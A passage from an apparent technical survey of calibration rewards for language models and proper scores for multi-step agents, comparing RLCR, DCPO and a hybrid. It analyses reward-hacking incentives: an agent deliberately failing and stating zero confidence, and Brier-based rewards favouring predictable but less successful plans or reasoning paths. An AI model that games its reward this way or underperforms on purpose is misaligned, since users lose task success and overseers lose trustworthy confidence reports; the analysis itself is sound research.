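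The hybrid's poor result on DeepMath does too. At a confidence of 0.3, a right answer earns 0.36 more than a wrong one under the hybrid, compared with 0.60 under RLCR. DCPO keeps the full advantage of 1 for the reasoning tokens, which may be why it preserved accuracy.

Details of the training algorithm may also matter. Ma and colleagues' formulas subtract the group's average reward and divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Damani and colleagues leave out the division, as do Tan and colleagues. A score that is proper for the raw reward may not stay proper after a division that depends on the outcomes. If Ma and colleagues also divided in their RLCR runs, those runs may understate what RLCR can do, and the division could explain why their RLCR model stated mostly extreme confidences, which a Brier score doesn't encourage.

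### Calibration scores for agents

An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching a website and placing an order, and its chance of success changes along the way. Raghu and colleagues ask it to state that chance at every step. If $c_t$ is the stated chance at step $t$ of $T$ and $a$ shows whether the task finally succeeds, their trajectory proper score is a weighted sum,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,S(c_t, a),$$

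where $S$ is a strictly proper score and the weights $w_t$ are positive and add up to 1. Only the true chance at every step gives the best expected score. By default, earlier steps count for more, because mistakes there can affect everything that follows. In a four-step task the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

Existing evaluations often reduce the sequence to one number before scoring it, such as the average or the last confidence. Stating 0.2 and then 0.8 gives the same average as stating 0.8 and then 0.2, so a score based on the average can't distinguish them. Computing ECE from such a number also brings back the problem that ECE doesn't penalize merged forecasts.

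Some runs reach a step limit before they succeed or fail. The exact version of the score weights the two outcomes by their probabilities at that point. When those probabilities are unknown, Raghu and colleagues count the run as a failure. The best report is then the chance of succeeding within the limit rather than eventually.

Their proof assumes the agent's behaviour is fixed, as it is in evaluation. If the score became the only reward, an agent could fail on purpose and state a confidence of 0 from the first step. Adding a reward of 1 for success and using the Brier score for $S$ removes that incentive. The expected reward for honest confidence is then the weighted average of $p_t^2$ over the steps and over possible runs, where $p_t$ is the true chance of success at step $t$. This average is never below 0, which is the reward for deliberate failure.

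The squares still favour predictable plans, even those that succeed less often. Suppose plan A succeeds half the time, and the agent can't tell whether it will succeed until the end. Plan A's expected reward is 0.5² = 0.25. Plan B succeeds only 40% of the time, but the agent knows the result before it first states a confidence, so it can always report 0 or 1 correctly. Plan B's expected reward is 0.40, so training would favour it.

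RLCR gives the same incentive on a single question if the model can choose between two ways of reasoning before it states its confidence. Damani and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares answers whose chances of being right are already fixed.
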